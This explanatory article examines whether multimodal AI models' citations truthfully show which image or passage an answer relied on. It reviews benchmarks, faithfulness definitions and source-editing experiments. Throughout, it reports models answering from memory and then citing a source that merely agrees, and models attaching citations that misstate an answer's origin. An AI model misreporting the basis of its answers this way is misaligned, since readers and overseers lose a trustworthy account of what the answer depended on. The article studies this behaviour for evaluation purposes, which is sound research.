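# Can multimodal models truthfully report which image or passage their answer relied on?

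## What a citation says about an answer

A citation in an AI assistant's answer links one factual statement, or claim, to a source, which is one passage or image in the material the assistant received for the question. Assistants that search the web or a company's files now cite routinely, and many of them run on multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text as input. Readers tend to take a citation both as evidence, because they can open the source and check the claim, and as a sign of where the claim came from, like a footnote in a history book.

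A cited page can support an answer without being its source. Training stores many facts in a model's weights, so the model can answer from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree. The page is still sound evidence for the claim, even though the citation misstates where the answer came from. Somebody who only wants to know whether the claim is true may not care. It matters more to a reader who trusts an answer because a health agency seems to stand behind it, or to anyone trying to predict what the assistant will do once the page is out of date or someone has tampered with it. Images make the source harder to identify, because the same number may be in a chart, in the paragraph beside it and in the model's memory, and the answer reads the same whichever of them produced it.

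### How passages and images reach the model

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches material first and the model writes its answer with that material in its input. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2025) describes the steps for questions about pictures. Someone submits a photo with a question such as "what's this metal gear assembly for?", and the model writes several search queries. A retriever then compares each query with a database of 2.5 million texts and images using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place items with similar content near one another. The model receives the closest matches along with the question and the photo, and writes a long answer with bracketed numbers that point to the matches.

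Models that use OpenAI's search tool can search the live web, open a page and search within it, repeating these steps if needed. The tool returns inline citations and a separate, often longer, list of every URL consulted. A page can therefore shape an answer without being cited inline.

A multimodal model converts its input into one sequence of tokens, the units that a language model processes. It splits text into word fragments and each image into a grid of patches, then places the patch tokens among the text tokens. Attention lets each position in the sequence draw on the others, which mixes information from text and images over many layers, and the words the model outputs carry no label showing which inputs they came from.

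Products let models read images more freely than they let them cite images. According to *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for that feature of its Claude models, only text can be cited for now, so a scanned PDF without extractable text cannot be cited. OpenAI's tool returns image results separately from the written message, and Grok, xAI's assistant, may embed an image in its answer in place of a numbered citation. A model that can cite only text must either leave a number it read off a chart uncited or cite a nearby sentence, which would misstate where the number came from. Some research systems can cite images. Song and colleagues have models cite whole images by number, and *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a model to return a box around the part of the image that holds the evidence. Such systems are still uncommon. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), Schreieder, Schopf and Färber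 surveyed 134 papers and found that 96% of them deal with citations to text.

### Three ways of making a citation

Many assistants write their citations along with the answer. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT five numbered passages, an instruction to cite them and two worked examples, and the model produced the bracketed numbers as ordinary output. Claude also chooses what to cite and writes the citation in a standard format, which software then converts into a quoted passage and its location.

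Other systems write the answer first and add citations afterwards. Gao and colleagues also tested this approach by having ChatGPT answer without any passages, then using a retriever to find the best-matching passage for each statement. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the answers contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% when the model had the passages in its input. The cited passages fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6% when the model had the passages. Even a 2023 model could therefore answer these questions nearly as well from memory, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a model used its passages.

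Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service that adds citations to existing text, including text written by a person. It compares each sentence with a set of reference passages and cites the passages that support it. If a person wrote the sentence, the citation cannot show that a model used the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call citations added afterwards unfaithful by design. That describes the procedure better than it describes every result, since a later search may happen to find the passage that the model used.

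Citations can also be computed from a model's internal activity, as *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) does for documents that mix text and images. The method runs Qwen3-VL-30B, an open multimodal model, over the document, the question and a finished answer. It records how strongly certain attention heads attend from the words of the question and answer to each part of the document. An image's score is the average over its patches, and a text span's score comes from a sliding window of tokens. Images and text spans have separate thresholds, and those that score above them become citations. Related methods remove parts of the input and measure the effect on the output.

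There is more reason to treat citations of this kind as statements of where an answer came from, but tests of them do not always check this. The *MultAttnAttrib* benchmark supplies ready-made answers and scores each citation against the passage or image used to create the question. A high score shows that the method finds supporting evidence, but does not show whether a model writing its own answer would have relied on that evidence.

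### Support, reliance and report

A source supports a claim when its content shows the claim to be true. Anyone who has the claim and the source can judge support without running the model. Reliance is the causal dependence of a claim on a source, and testing it requires changing the source and running the model again. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) contrasts the questions "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" A further question is whether the model's self-report matches its reliance. A self-report is anything the model outputs about what its answer depended on, such as a citation or the sentence "I read this off the chart."

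Wallat and colleagues build support and reliance into their definition of a faithful citation, which they framed for text documents. Let *s* be a statement in the answer and *A* the set of documents that the model has retrieved. A citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if

- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* has a causal effect on *s*.

The published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) defines support and causal effect for the claim behind a statement, rather than for the statement's words as before. This small change is useful for cases like the paper's example of an answer about penguins with a citation marker on the single word "tallest". It is hard to see how a passage could support an adjective alone, but it can easily support the claim that the emperor penguin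 is the tallest penguin in the world.

The paper acknowledges that "causal effect" is abstract, so it adds two conditions, both more concrete, that every faithful citation should meet. If somebody alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either give a different statement or reach the same one differently, for instance by using another document or its memory. If somebody adds irrelevant documents to the input and the answer doesn't change, the citation shouldn't change either.

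An outsider can add irrelevant documents and check what happens, and the researchers built their own experiment on this condition. The condition on altered information is harder to check because the model may keep its answer as long as it reaches it in a different way, which the output does not show. The researchers leave this condition to future work because, they argue, testing it requires a better understanding of the model's internal decisions.

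A more workable definition of reliance keeps to what an experimenter can observe. Run the model on a question with its sources and note the claim. Change one source in the respect that matters, hold everything else fixed, and run the model again. If the claim changes accordingly, the model relied on that source. Since models usually pick their words partly at random, the careful version compares probabilities over repeated runs:

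effect of source *a* = P(claim | all sources) − P(claim | same sources, with *a* changed)

If a claim changes when the source is changed, this shows that the model relied on the source. An unchanged claim shows only that the model could have made it without the source, and the model may still have used the source in its original answer.

### The capital of Germany

Wallat and colleagues illustrate their definition with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers "Berlin" and cites a document. The example and its diagram yield five cases.

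| Content of the cited document | What produced "Berlin" | Support | Reliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital | this document | yes | yes | faithful citation |
| Berlin is the capital | memory | yes | no | correct but unfaithful |
| Berlin has the best night-life | memory | no | no | unfaithful and wrong |
| Bonn is no longer the capital | this document, with other information | no | yes | related context, unfaithful |
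| Bonn is the capital | memory | no | no | incorrect citation |

When the cited document does name Berlin as the capital, a faithful citation looks the same as an unfaithful one. The unfaithful one is a post-rationalisation, meaning that the model reached its answer without a source and then cited one that fits. Wallat and colleagues suspect that the model may find a fitting source just by matching words, which would explain how a remark about night-life could be cited for a claim about a capital city. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) puts unfaithful citations at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, again for text alone.

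If the document about Bonn's lost status helped to produce the answer, perhaps by ruling Bonn out, then citing it accurately reports what the answer depended on. The citation still fails the definition of a faithful citation, because nobody could learn from that document that Berlin is the capital. So an unfaithful citation can be an accurate self-report, and an audit that only counts faithful citations won't distinguish it from an inaccurate one.

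When a model answers from memory, Wallat and colleagues would have it omit the citation or name "model memory" as its source. That would also be a true report, although memory cannot be faithfully cited in their sense because it is not among the retrieved documents.

An experimenter can intervene by changing "Berlin" to "Hamburg" in the cited document and running the model again. If the answer becomes Hamburg, the model relies on the document. If it remains Berlin, this doesn't show that the original answer came from memory. The model may have taken Berlin from the document the first time and used memory only when the document contradicted a fact it had learned very firmly in training. Famous facts are therefore poor test cases for reliance.

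### A chart and a paragraph with the same figure

Suppose someone asks what share of trips in a city were made by bicycle last year. The retriever returns a chart with a bar labelled 31% and a paragraph that gives the same figure in words. The model answers 31% and cites the chart. The chart supports the claim, but the model may have relied on the paragraph instead.

When a chart and a paragraph both give the figure 31, a model may still answer 31 after either one is deleted alone. Testing one source at a time would then suggest that the model relied on neither. But if it can't give a figure with both deleted, its answer depended on having at least one of them. In such a case the chart and the paragraph are redundant sources, meaning that each is enough on its own to produce the answer.

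These results have several possible explanations. The model may have copied 31 from the paragraph, and would have used the chart only if the paragraph were missing. It may have done the reverse, in which case its citation is accurate. Or both sources may have made 31 more likely, and either alone would have been enough to produce that answer.

Editing the sources gives stronger evidence than deleting them. If f(24, 31) = 31 and f(31, 24) = 24, the answer follows the paragraph when the two sources disagree, so a citation to the chart looks doubtful. But the sources agreed in the original run, and the model may well process conflicting sources differently from matching ones. Finding the same pattern across many charts would strengthen the inference, but it still wouldn't directly show which source the model used in that run.

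The model's memory can also be a redundant source. If the model still answers 31 without the chart and the paragraph, it has memorized the number, and editing the input can't remove that memory. Using an invented number that no training data could contain avoids this problem, but the chart and the paragraph would still both contain the answer.

Song and colleagues tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that cited images supported the models' sentences less well than cited texts did. The gap widened when the retrieved material included both images and text. They infer that the models rely mainly on text, which gives some reason to suspect that a model used a passage rather than an image. However, their scores measure how well a source supports a sentence, which is only indirect evidence that the model relied on that source.

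It is easier to tell which sources an answer relied on when each supplies a different part of it. In the mixed items of the *MultAttnAttrib* benchmark, the image must support one part of the answer and the text another, so removing either should make the answer worse. The benchmark also excludes text questions whose evidence appeared in too many places. A web search doesn't filter its results this way, and for a popular fact it may return the same sentence from half a dozen sites.

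When sources are redundant, an intervention can establish that the answer depended on the group, but not which member the model relied on in a given run. Methods that divide credit among the members do so by applying a sharing rule. A model that cited both the chart and the paragraph would hardly be at fault. Gao and colleagues deliberately chose not to penalise redundant citations, because human writers also add credibility by citing more sources than they need.

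### Why a false report need not be a lie

When a model answers "Berlin" from memory and cites a document for it, the citation misstates where the answer came from. Calling the model dishonest also implies that it had information about what produced its answer and reported something else. Wallat and colleagues classify citations that a model writes with its answer as self-explanations, along with the step-by-step reasoning that models write out. A self-explanation is more output from the same network, and the computation that produces it may not have access to whatever caused the answer.

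Van Dort and Heuss have examined this most closely so far, though only with text. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, simple questions such as what the capital of Uganda is, each once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, copying internal values from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

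The decision to cite depended largely on whether names matched. Patching the values at the word "Uganda" in the question, where the text was the same in both runs, was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer word, where one would expect a record of how the model got its answer, were not among the most influential. Scaling up the components that promoted citing, by a factor of 1.2, produced more than 90% of the missing citations, with negligible effect on whether the answers were correct.

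Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run as a separate process alongside answering, guided by rules of thumb. On that account, a false citation is a wrong guess by a process that had no information about where the answer came from. Their evidence comes from one eight-billion-parameter model on short factual questions, and they note that patching finds the places in the model that matter but doesn't trace the routes between them. Larger multimodal models may have better access to the causes of their answers. Showing that one of them was dishonest would take both a wrong citation and evidence that the true origin was present inside the model in a form the citing process could use.

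## Checking whether the cited image or passage supports the claim

Most published citation scores measure whether the cited source supports the claim, because judging this doesn't require running the model again. These scores can rule out a citation, since a source that doesn't support a claim can't be faithfully cited for it.

### From an answer to a score

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, set out the steps of this check for questions about videos with sound. A model first picks out the sentences that can be checked against the input and drops those that only draw conclusions, such as "therefore the statement is incorrect". It splits each remaining sentence into single claims, replaces pronouns with names so that every claim makes sense alone, and attaches the sentence's citations to each claim. A person or another model then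 judges whether the cited material supports each claim. If annotators have already marked which sources hold the answer, a program can also compare the citations with those marks.

Splitting sentences into claims matters because a sentence like "cycling reached 31% of trips after the city built 40 km of lanes" makes two claims, and a chart may support only one. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* that scoring whole sentences favours unnatural writing with one fact per sentence. For reports written from text alone, their ranking of systems by how well citations supported single claims had a correlation of 0.79 with human judgments, against 0.66 for a sentence-level score.

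Three quantities summarise the judge's decisions:

- citation recall = claims fully supported by their cited sources ÷ all claims
- citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Suppose an answer makes three claims about cycling in a city:

- "Cyclists made 31% of trips" cites a chart that shows the figure and a photo of a bike lane that doesn't.
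- "The share was 24% five years earlier" cites a paragraph that gives the figure.
- "The city built 40 km of lanes" cites the photo again, which can't show this.

Two of the three claims have full support, so recall is 67%. Two of the four citations support their claim, so precision is 50%, and F1 is 57%.

The comparison with annotated evidence checks the set of sources cited anywhere in the answer against the set the annotators marked, without matching sources to individual claims. If the annotators marked the chart and the paragraph, and the answer cites both plus the photo, source precision is 2/3, source recall is 2/2 and source F1 is 80%. Exact match gives credit only if the two sets are identical, so this answer scores zero because it also cites the photo.

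An answer could score well on all these measures by citing one easy claim and leaving the rest uncited. Wan and colleagues therefore multiply F1 by coverage, the share of checkable sentences that have at least one citation. If the example had a fourth checkable sentence with no citation, coverage would be 75% and the combined score 43%.

Benchmarks also give different amounts of credit for partial support, so their scores can't be compared directly.

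### Supported by a source the annotators did not mark

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCITEBENCH*, assembled 3,000 questions about papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Two thousand ask for explanations and come from peer review. A reviewer asked a question, the paper's authors replied by pointing to a figure, table or passage, and annotators linked the question to that evidence. GPT-4o generated the other thousand, which ask for a fact stated directly in one item. For each question, a model received five items, including the annotated evidence and distractors from the same paper.

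GPT-4o had the highest citation F1 of the eleven models, all of which are now old. On explanation questions with a single annotated source, it scored 84.2% on citation F1 but only 24.5% on exact match. On the simpler factual questions, it scored 91.5% and 69.5%.

GPT-4o's source F1 of 56.8% on the explanation questions helps explain the gap. When a question has one annotated source, an answer that cites it along with another item can score at most 67%. If the reported F1 is an average over answers, at least 48% of the answers must have cited the annotated source along with something else. With the exact matches included, GPT-4o cited the annotated source in at least 73% of its answers.

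The high citation F1 suggests that many of GPT-4o's extra citations supported what it wrote. Papers often state a result in a table and repeat it in the text, and the authors' reply to a reviewer may have mentioned only one of these places. Exact match also favours models that cite sparingly. Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller model, beat GPT-4o on exact match with 35.4%, though its citation F1 was only 58.5%.

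GPT-4o still had trouble choosing sources. When Hu and colleagues showed it a question and the five items and asked only which item would help most, it chose the annotated one 60% of the time, and no other model they tested did better.

### Is support from images really weaker?

In the same test, GPT-4o picked the right item more often when it was a passage than when it was a figure, a first sign of a gap between text and images. Song and colleagues found a much larger gap in support. Dong, Chang and colleagues found the reverse in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering* (2025). They gave 60 models questions about long documents with 15 or 20 candidate sources, most of them distractors chosen because they resembled the question or the answer.

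| Test | Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: choosing the most useful of five sources | GPT-4o | 73% | 52% (figures) |
| Song and colleagues: citation precision, images and text retrieved together | average of four models | 71.9% | 26.8% |
| Dong and colleagues: F1 against annotated sources, 20 candidates | GPT-4.1 | 52.0% | 80.7% |

The reversal probably comes from the questions. Dong and colleagues discarded questions that had no visual content, and in their data an image was about twice as likely as a passage to be relevant. When they replaced every image with a written description, GPT-4.1 scored 79.3% on the images and 49.4% on the text, almost the same as with the actual images. A gap in either direction can therefore reflect which sources the annotators marked as much as how well a model reads images.

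That caution doesn't fully account for the gap in *MAVIS*, because the gap changed with the input. When the models received only images, citation precision for images was 46.9%. It fell to 26.8% when the retriever also returned text, while precision for text fell only from 75.2% to 71.9%. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o five images and then added one passage. The share of images they counted as used fell from 58% to 26%.

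They then had the models take notes on what each source showed before seeing the question or the user's photo, and answer from those notes. Precision for images, still measured against the original images, rose from 26.8% to 56.0%, probably because the question had led the models to read things into the images that weren't there.

Hu and colleagues looked for a cause inside Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged attention across the model's heads and adjusted for the length of each source, so that an image wouldn't score higher just for having more tokens. Text received 83.7% of the attention in the early layers and 77.5% in the later ones. They also had the model complete a sentence that ended in "According to Figure". It named the right figure, but as it did so, much of its attention was on labels such as "[1]" and "Figure 2".

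This fits the idea that the model favours text, but it is weak evidence about reliance because it comes from one small model and a single example sentence. A token can also receive a lot of attention without changing the output, and some of the attention to text may come from the model looking up the labels it needs to cite anything.

### Citing part of a page

A citation to a whole page leaves the reader to find the evidence on it. In *VISA*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) instead had models draw a box around the evidence in a screenshot. They counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the annotated box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

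Given only the screenshot that contained the answer, Qwen2-VL-72B answered 60.4% of the Wikipedia questions correctly but drew only 1.5% of the boxes around the evidence correctly. It may have found the evidence but been unable to express its position as coordinates, or it may have already known many of the answers. The scores don't distinguish these explanations. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on the task did much better at drawing boxes, getting 54.2% right, and 32.3% when it had to choose among three screenshots.

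Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a more recent model, did poorly on the same kind of task in *MCite-RL*. Its boxes overlapped the annotated ones by an average of 0.5% on Wikipedia pages and 15.5% on financial documents. But it had to use a search-and-crop procedure that it hadn't been trained on, and it answered only 12.8% of the Wikipedia questions correctly, so the procedure may partly explain the low overlap.

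Overlap is also an imperfect measure of support. If the annotated box surrounds a table of ten equal rows and the model marks only the row that holds the answer, the overlap is 10%. That counts as a miss, though most readers would prefer the smaller box. *MCite-RL* therefore used a judge model to decide whether the cropped region was enough to support the answer. The judge accepted 28% of Claude's boxes on financial documents.

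### What makes an image hard to judge

A claim may depend on one bar in a chart or one panel of a figure, and a citation to the whole image doesn't show which one. Hu and colleagues treat all the panels of a figure as one source, so a model that read the wrong panel would still get credit for citing the figure.

Captions cause a different problem because they can state what the image shows. Hu and colleagues ran their whole benchmark with and without captions. With captions, GPT-4o's citation F1 rose from 76.5% to 87.4%, while its exact match barely changed, from 38.5% to 39.1%. So GPT-4o chose the annotated sources about as often as before, but the sources it cited supported its claims better. Some of those claims may have relied on the caption alone. GPT-4o-mini's citation F1 fell by six points with captions, so they don't help every model.

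In most of these studies, the judge that decides whether an image supports a claim is itself a multimodal model, and it can misread a chart just as the model under test can. If the judge missed a fifth of the genuine support in images and almost none in text, that alone would make image citations score lower than text citations. But judge error can't easily explain why precision in *MAVIS* doubled once the models took notes first, since the judge and the images stayed the same.

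GPT models' judgments of whether a source supports a claim agree only partly with human judgments. In *MCiteBench*, GPT-4o agreed with people at an F1 of about 0.8 on 457 such decisions. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's scores correlated with human scores at 0.90 for recall and 0.80 for precision, with image and text sources pooled.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder when the source is a video. The best judge that Wan and colleagues tried reached an F1 of 73% against human labels. Martin and colleagues tested several models on whether a video supports a claim, and accuracy ranged from 22% to 80%. They call automatic verification the bottleneck. Neither study tested retrieved still images, which may be easier to check.

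In Wan and colleagues' results for questions that require reasoning about lecture-style videos, human annotators gave Gemini 3 Pro's citations an F1 of 24.8%, while the automatic judge gave them 67.3%. The annotators scored answers to ten questions and the judge scored answers to a hundred others, so the different samples may explain some of the gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the automatic judge may score citations too highly when the evidence is a complicated plot.

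Newer models seem to be better at judging still images. In *SciTrue* (2026), eleven models decided whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim, and both Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Gemma-4-31B beat the task's baseline, OpenAI's o4-mini. The paper concludes that reading the image is no longer the main obstacle. Its best reported result, 93.5%, comes from finding pairs of related claims and ranking one against the other, but someone checking a real citation usually has only one claim.

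### Newer models and missing citations

Wan and colleagues found that even the best of the models they tested, which included Gemini 3, failed to support roughly 30–35% of their claims. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) scored 25 models on 140 tasks that call for a full research report with citations. Models that wrote well did not always use evidence soundly, and consistency between text and images remained a major weakness.

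Models that are equally accurate can also differ in citation quality. On the lecture-style videos, Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash both answered 86.0% of the questions correctly when they had to cite, but Pro's combined score for coverage and support was 41.8 and Flash's was 56.9. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models often answer from memory and invent the citations.

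The separate scores suggest a more ordinary explanation. When Gemini 3 Pro did cite, its F1 was slightly higher than Flash's (67.3% against 64.5%), but its coverage was lower because it left more than a third of its checkable sentences uncited. Some of those answers may well have come from memory, though a missing citation doesn't show that, and it misleads a reader less than an invented one.

### What a perfect score would leave unknown

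A perfect score would still not show whether a model took the 31% from the chart it cited, from the paragraph beside it or from memory. Annotated evidence doesn't show which source the model used either, because it marks only where the answer can be found.

Some measures don't separate support from reliance. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) counts a retrieved source as "used" if it supports any claim in the answer, so the chart and the paragraph would both count as used even if the model had ignored them. The paper also defines a score for supported claims that did not rely on retrieval. This score counts supported claims that no retrieved source supports, but the paper counts a claim as supported only when some retrieved source supports it. Under these definitions the score should always be zero, yet the paper reports values as high as 17.2%.

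Another experiment in *MRAG-Suite* comes closer to testing reliance. Ji ran models with only the correct evidence and again with only distractors. On questions about technical plots, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 41.4% with the correct evidence to 5.9% with only distractors. On questions about natural photos, it was 29.8% with the correct evidence and 30.9% with only distractors. The correct photos did not improve overall accuracy, but a citation to one of them could still have passed a support check.

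Support scores can improve even when the citations have less to do with how the model reached its answer. Wan and colleagues compared citations that a model wrote along with its answer to citations that the same model added afterwards. On the dataset that mostly asks what can be seen or heard in a video, adding citations afterwards raised Gemini 3 Pro's combined score from 51.7 to 65.2 and Qwen3-VL-Instruct's from 25.5 to 69.4. Qwen's score was then level with the best Gemini result, although Qwen had answered only half of the questions correctly. On the lecture-style videos, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 41.8 to 36.9.

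Vision-only models such as Qwen3-VL cannot process sound, yet up to 31.6% of their citations pointed to the audio track. Someone who listened to the cited seconds might well hear the claim spoken and mark the citation as supported, even though the model could not have used the audio.

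## Editing a source to see whether the answer follows it

Value substitution means changing a detail in a cited document, such as "Berlin" to "Hamburg", and asking the question again. The method requires only the model's answers, so anyone who controls the sources can use it, even on a commercial model whose internal workings are hidden. It is easiest with text, where replacing a number takes one line of code.

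### Replacing a fact in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used value substitution on text to estimate how often a model answers from memory when its passages also contain the answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a question with five retrieved passages and record its answer.
2. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. Drop the case if the question contains the number too.
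3. Replace the number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. Ask the question again and check which number the new answer contains.

An answer counts as coming from the passages if it contains only the new number, and from memory if it contains only the old one. Answers with neither number are excluded, as are most answers with both.

memory rate = answers that keep the old value ÷ (answers that keep the old value + answers that take the new one)

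In one case, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967". The answer is wrong, but the citation correctly shows where the year came from. In another, the question was who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages dated the film to 1952, but the same model gave its real year, 1977, and cited three passages. This tests only the year, so the actor's name, which the question asked for, may still have come from the passages.

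### How many answers kept the old value

The researchers asked each of six open models (five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model) 800 factual questions. The size in each model's name is roughly its number of parameters in billions.

| Model | Kept the old value | Cited a passage when keeping it | Cited a passage when taking the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
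| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited a passage about as often when they kept the old value as when they took the new one, so a citation is almost no help in telling which they did. In the edited runs, the citations for old values were clearly wrong. None of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its 35 remembered values contained the value. In ordinary use, the passages would agree with the model's memory, and a reader who checked them would find nothing wrong.

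Larger Qwen models kept the old value more often, probably because they had memorised more. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the old value without any passages in 220 cases, and it kept that value in 13.2% of them. Where it couldn't, it kept the old value in only 2.9% of cases, or six in total. In those six, the passages may have helped the model recall the year, or the edit may have left some trace of the old value.

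In the other 191 of the 220 cases, the model could give the value without the passages, but its answer still followed the edited ones. Deleting the passages would probably have left many of the original answers unchanged, so editing detected a dependence that deletion could have missed.

These rates apply only to answers that share a number with their passages. About 70% of the answers to the factual questions do, but far fewer of the long explanations and lists. The rates also vary with the number of worked examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B kept the old value in 5.4% of cases with no examples and in 12.6% with four.

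### The copy left in the title

An early version of the experiment changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year as 2029 in its text. If the model copied 2016 from the title, the procedure counted the answer as coming from memory.

Abbas and colleagues found the mistake by having people label answers without seeing the automatic labels. The human and automatic labels disagreed in 18 of 97 cases, and this mistake accounted for 15 of those disagreements. The researchers then edited titles as well and dropped cases in which the question contained the value. The memory rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. For Qwen2.5-7B on questions that ask for a list, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%.

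If the answer doesn't change after an edit, that is evidence that the model answered from memory only if no copy of the old value remains in the input. A copy can remain in many more places in a web page than in a title, including the page's address, image descriptions and images.

### Edits too large to believe

The size of the edit shouldn't matter if the test measures where the original answer came from, because the model had already written that answer. Yet the measured rate rose with every increase in size:

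| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the answers that counted as remembered under the largest edit would have counted as coming from the passages under the smallest edit, probably because an absurd date makes the model fall back on what it learned in training. Abbas and colleagues accept this, and describe their measure as one of resistance to contradicting evidence rather than of an answer's origin in general.

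The figures for the smallest edit are the most informative, but they are still subject to two opposing errors. The rate could be too high because a model that took the year from a passage may reject even a small change, or too low because a model that answered from memory may change its answer when the passages contradict it. The experiment doesn't show which error is larger.

Qwen2.5-14B often gave the new value with a warning that it might be wrong. When the edited passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, its answer gave that year with two citations, then added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be an error. Similar warnings appeared in 140 of its records, a quarter of the total, compared with one for Qwen2.5-7B and five for Llama. The warnings became more common as the edits grew larger, rising from 43 cases to 140 to 193.

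The table of results counts these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither choice describes them well, since they take the number from the passages and the doubt from memory. They are better self-reports than answers that copy or correct the number without comment, because the reader learns what the source gives and that the model has reason to distrust it.

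### Changing what an image shows

Editing a chart takes more care than editing a passage. Painting a new label over a bar leaves the bar at its old height, so the model can still read the old value from it. *VICO* (2026), a method that rewrites chart questions to vary their difficulty, avoids this by editing the data table behind the chart and redrawing the chart. It also keeps numerical changes small enough for the new chart to look plausible.

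The edit can also be too small. If a model misreads an unlabelled bar by two or three points, nobody can tell whether a change from 31 to 33 affected its answer. The edit should be larger than the model's usual reading error but still small enough to be plausible.

Editing a photograph requires an image editor, which may alter more than the intended sign or object. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which the editor processes the picture without being asked to change anything. If the answer still changes, the editor's traces are responsible. Visible traces can have a large effect. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) showed models pictures of text. Colouring only the words that contained the answer changed how often the models followed the picture far more than colouring all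 of the text did.

Replacing a number in a source is a better test of whether the answer relied on it than blurring the number. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred labels in scientific figures so that nobody could recover them, and GPT-5.2 made up the content in 96% of cases. An invented number doesn't show whether the model had relied on the original label.

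The answer can also appear in the text around an image, including the caption, the nearby prose, any text layer in a PDF and the alt text (the description a web page stores for people who can't see the image). The text may give the answer in rounded or derived form, such as "nearly a third of trips" or "up seven points from 24%". *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) therefore separates questions that a caption can answer from those that only the pixels can answer, and checks the second kind against all the text the retriever can find.

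Changing the number in both the chart and its caption tests whether the answer relies on the two as one source. Testing whether the model read the chart itself requires removing the number from the caption and alt text, because an answer that matches an edited caption may have come from the caption alone.

### Tests with edited images

Most published tests with edited images use a single picture that contradicts how things usually look. In these tests, "memory" refers more to general expectations about the world than to a learned fact.

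Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, compared original pictures with edited versions with, for example, a missing part, an extra wing or a changed logo. GPT-5, a model from 2025, correctly answered 78.3% of questions about the originals and 46.7% of those about the edited versions. In 51.3% of its answers about the edited versions, it gave the usual answer instead of what the picture showed. The prompts reminded the model of the usual answer, so this last figure probably overstates how often it would do this without the reminder.

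In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs and had people check the edits. In one photograph, they erased a skateboard's wheels and asked what the wheels were made of. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 64.5% of such questions about erased objects correctly. Many of these questions were leading too.

A model's probabilities can show a partial effect that a single answer would hide. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), the model LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a 78% probability as the next word after "The wolf is howling at the". When shown a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, it gave "moon" 17% and "sun" 26%. The picture clearly affected the answer, although more than half of the probability went to other words.

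In *Read Before You Use*, Kim, Min and Jung (2026) ran the test closest to retrieval. They studied AI agents that store screenshots and written logs and later answer questions from them. They changed a fact in a stored image by erasing the text and writing a different value in its place. For example, they changed a filename shown in a screenshot from main_yolo.py to detect.py. They made 115 such image edits and 732 edits to stored text.

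When asked directly about the edited fact in an image, Qwen3-VL-4B gave the new value 88.7% of the time. When asked the original question, it gave an answer that reflected the new value only 48.7% of the time. So in at least 40% of cases, the model could read the changed fact but its answer to the original question didn't reflect it. For edited text, the rate was about the same on the direct question (88.5%) and lower on the original question (40.0%).

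Memory is an unlikely explanation, since these facts come from individual work sessions. Many of the answers may just be wrong. Even with unedited evidence, the same model read every relevant fact and still answered incorrectly in about 30% of cases. A low rate of following the edit therefore doesn't by itself show that the answers came from another source, so it matters to record whether each answer keeps the old value, takes the new one or gives something else.

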